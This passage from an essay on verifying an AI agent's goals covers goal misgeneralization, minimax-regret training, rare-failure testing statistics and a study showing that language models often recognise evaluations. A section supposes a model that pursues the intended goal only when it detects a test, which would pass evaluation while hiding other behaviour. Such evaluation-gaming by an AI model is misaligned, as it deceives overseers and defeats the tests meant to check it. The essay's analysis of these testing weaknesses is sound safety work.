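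The failure may be due more to the classifiers than to the networks. Reordering the units in a network's hidden layer doesn't change what the network computes. Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a classifier that reads the weights as a plain list of numbers has to learn that these orders are equivalent. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their classifiers' built-in biases might explain the result. A simpler test would be to run each network on points from both tasks and see which task's points it separates correctly. If this identifies the task, the weights contain the information and the classifiers failed to extract it.

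The result also does not carry over directly to activations. Most of the probes in the earlier experiments read one network's activations on many inputs, so the units were always in the same order. Rajcic and Søgaard's point about many possible implementations matters more when an engineer trains a probe on one network and applies it to another. Even then, different networks may share a mechanism, as the Sokoban networks did.

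The experiment may also not have been about goals, because a network that sorts points into two groups has a task but does not choose actions to bring anything about.

### More than one good interpretation

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue from Daniel Dennett's view that attributing a goal means adopting a useful way of predicting behaviour. On this view, several interpretations of the same agent can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. The measurement then describes how well a model fits the agent, and there may be no further fact about what the agent really wants.

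How much this matters depends on where the interpretations' predictions differ. "Wants the coin but is wrong about its position" and "wants the end of the level" both fit a run in which the agent passes a coin, but they may predict different behavior later, so an engineer has reason to keep testing them. She can use either interpretation to predict the agent if both give the same predictions for every possible environment and every possible intervention. But if their predictions match in every test she can run and differ for a situation the agent will meet in use, accepting both would leave her without a prediction for that situation.

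Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what their goals are. A simulation can reveal harmful behaviour even if nobody can name the goal behind it. But simulations still provide only a finite set of tests, and Rajcic and Søgaard recognise that their value depends on how closely they resemble real use.

### Finding the levels that matter

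If an agent pursues the wrong goal, only some levels will reveal it. Suppose these levels make up a share α of all levels, and the engineer tests *n* levels at random. She will miss all the revealing levels with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. If one level in 1,000 reveals the wrong goal, she has about a 37% chance of missing it in 1,000 tests, and needs about 3,000 tests to reduce that chance to 5%.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues examine the corresponding problem in training in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level *distinguishing* if a policy that is best for a substitute goal can do clearly worse on the intended one. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, an agent that pursues the substitute goal loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average may therefore accept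 this agent if α is no larger than ε.

An alternative is to train the agent against an adversary that looks for levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the agent's actual reward. If the agent ignores cheese away from the corner, the adversary keeps presenting mazes with cheese elsewhere. An agent within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret provably also earns within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available levels.

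In practice, the results depended on how well the adversary could find distinguishing levels. The experiments used three grid worlds, one with cheese usually in the corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. Agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong goal unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and keys worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. When regret was calculated exactly, the most flexible adversary prevented most of these failures in every world, even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

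In the world with keys and chests, training with that adversary did worse than ordinary training when the adversary had to estimate regret from the agent's past scores. The agent rarely earned a high reward on the distinguishing levels by chance, so the adversary underestimated the reward possible there. If no training level was distinguishing, the adversary helped only if it could create such levels by editing others.

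An engineer could use the same kind of search to choose tests, which would find rare failures faster than random sampling. She would need a reliable measure of the intended reward on unusual levels, as the training method does, and a set of levels that includes the ones that matter. For example, a search through mazes with cheese will never show how the agent responds to other yellow objects.

### Agents that recognise a test

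Behavioural tests also assume that an agent acts in a test as it would in use. This assumption is fairly safe for a maze agent without memory, which responds the same way to the same image wherever it appears. A language model, however, may act differently when a prompt contains clues that the model is being tested.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, had models judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83. Given a random test transcript and a random real one, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. A human baseline scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5.

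The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked to, which does not show that they then behave differently. But if a model pursued G whenever it recognised a test and something else otherwise, it would pass every test it recognised, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference. An engineer could make the tests harder to recognise, or look for an internal state that represents being in a test and check whether suppressing it changes the model's behaviour.

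### Writing out the claim

A claim to have verified an agent's goal should therefore have the form "over these environments, with these internals examined, the agent pursues G". Each part needs filling in:

| Part of the claim | What the engineer should state | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| over these environments | how she chose them and how many she used | rarer levels and environments of other kinds |
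| with these internals examined | which layers, which methods and on which inputs | mechanisms elsewhere in the network |
| the agent | the exact weights | copies trained again from another random seed |
| pursues | what counts as pursuit, and whether the agent could recognise the tests | behaviour outside tests |
| G | which other goals the tests ruled out | finer descriptions of G that nobody tested |

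Suppose an engineer tests a coin agent on 3,000 random levels where the coin can be in any accessible place, and the agent reaches it every time. She could write, "I did not examine the network's internals. On levels from this generator, it goes to the coin and not to the right-hand end of the level. With 95% confidence, it fails on at most about 0.1% of them."

If she then found a state that marks the coin's position and showed that patching it redirects the agent, she could also describe how the network finds the coin on the levels where she patched that state. She still could not justify writing "coin" instead of "yellow disc", because every yellow disc in her tests was a coin.
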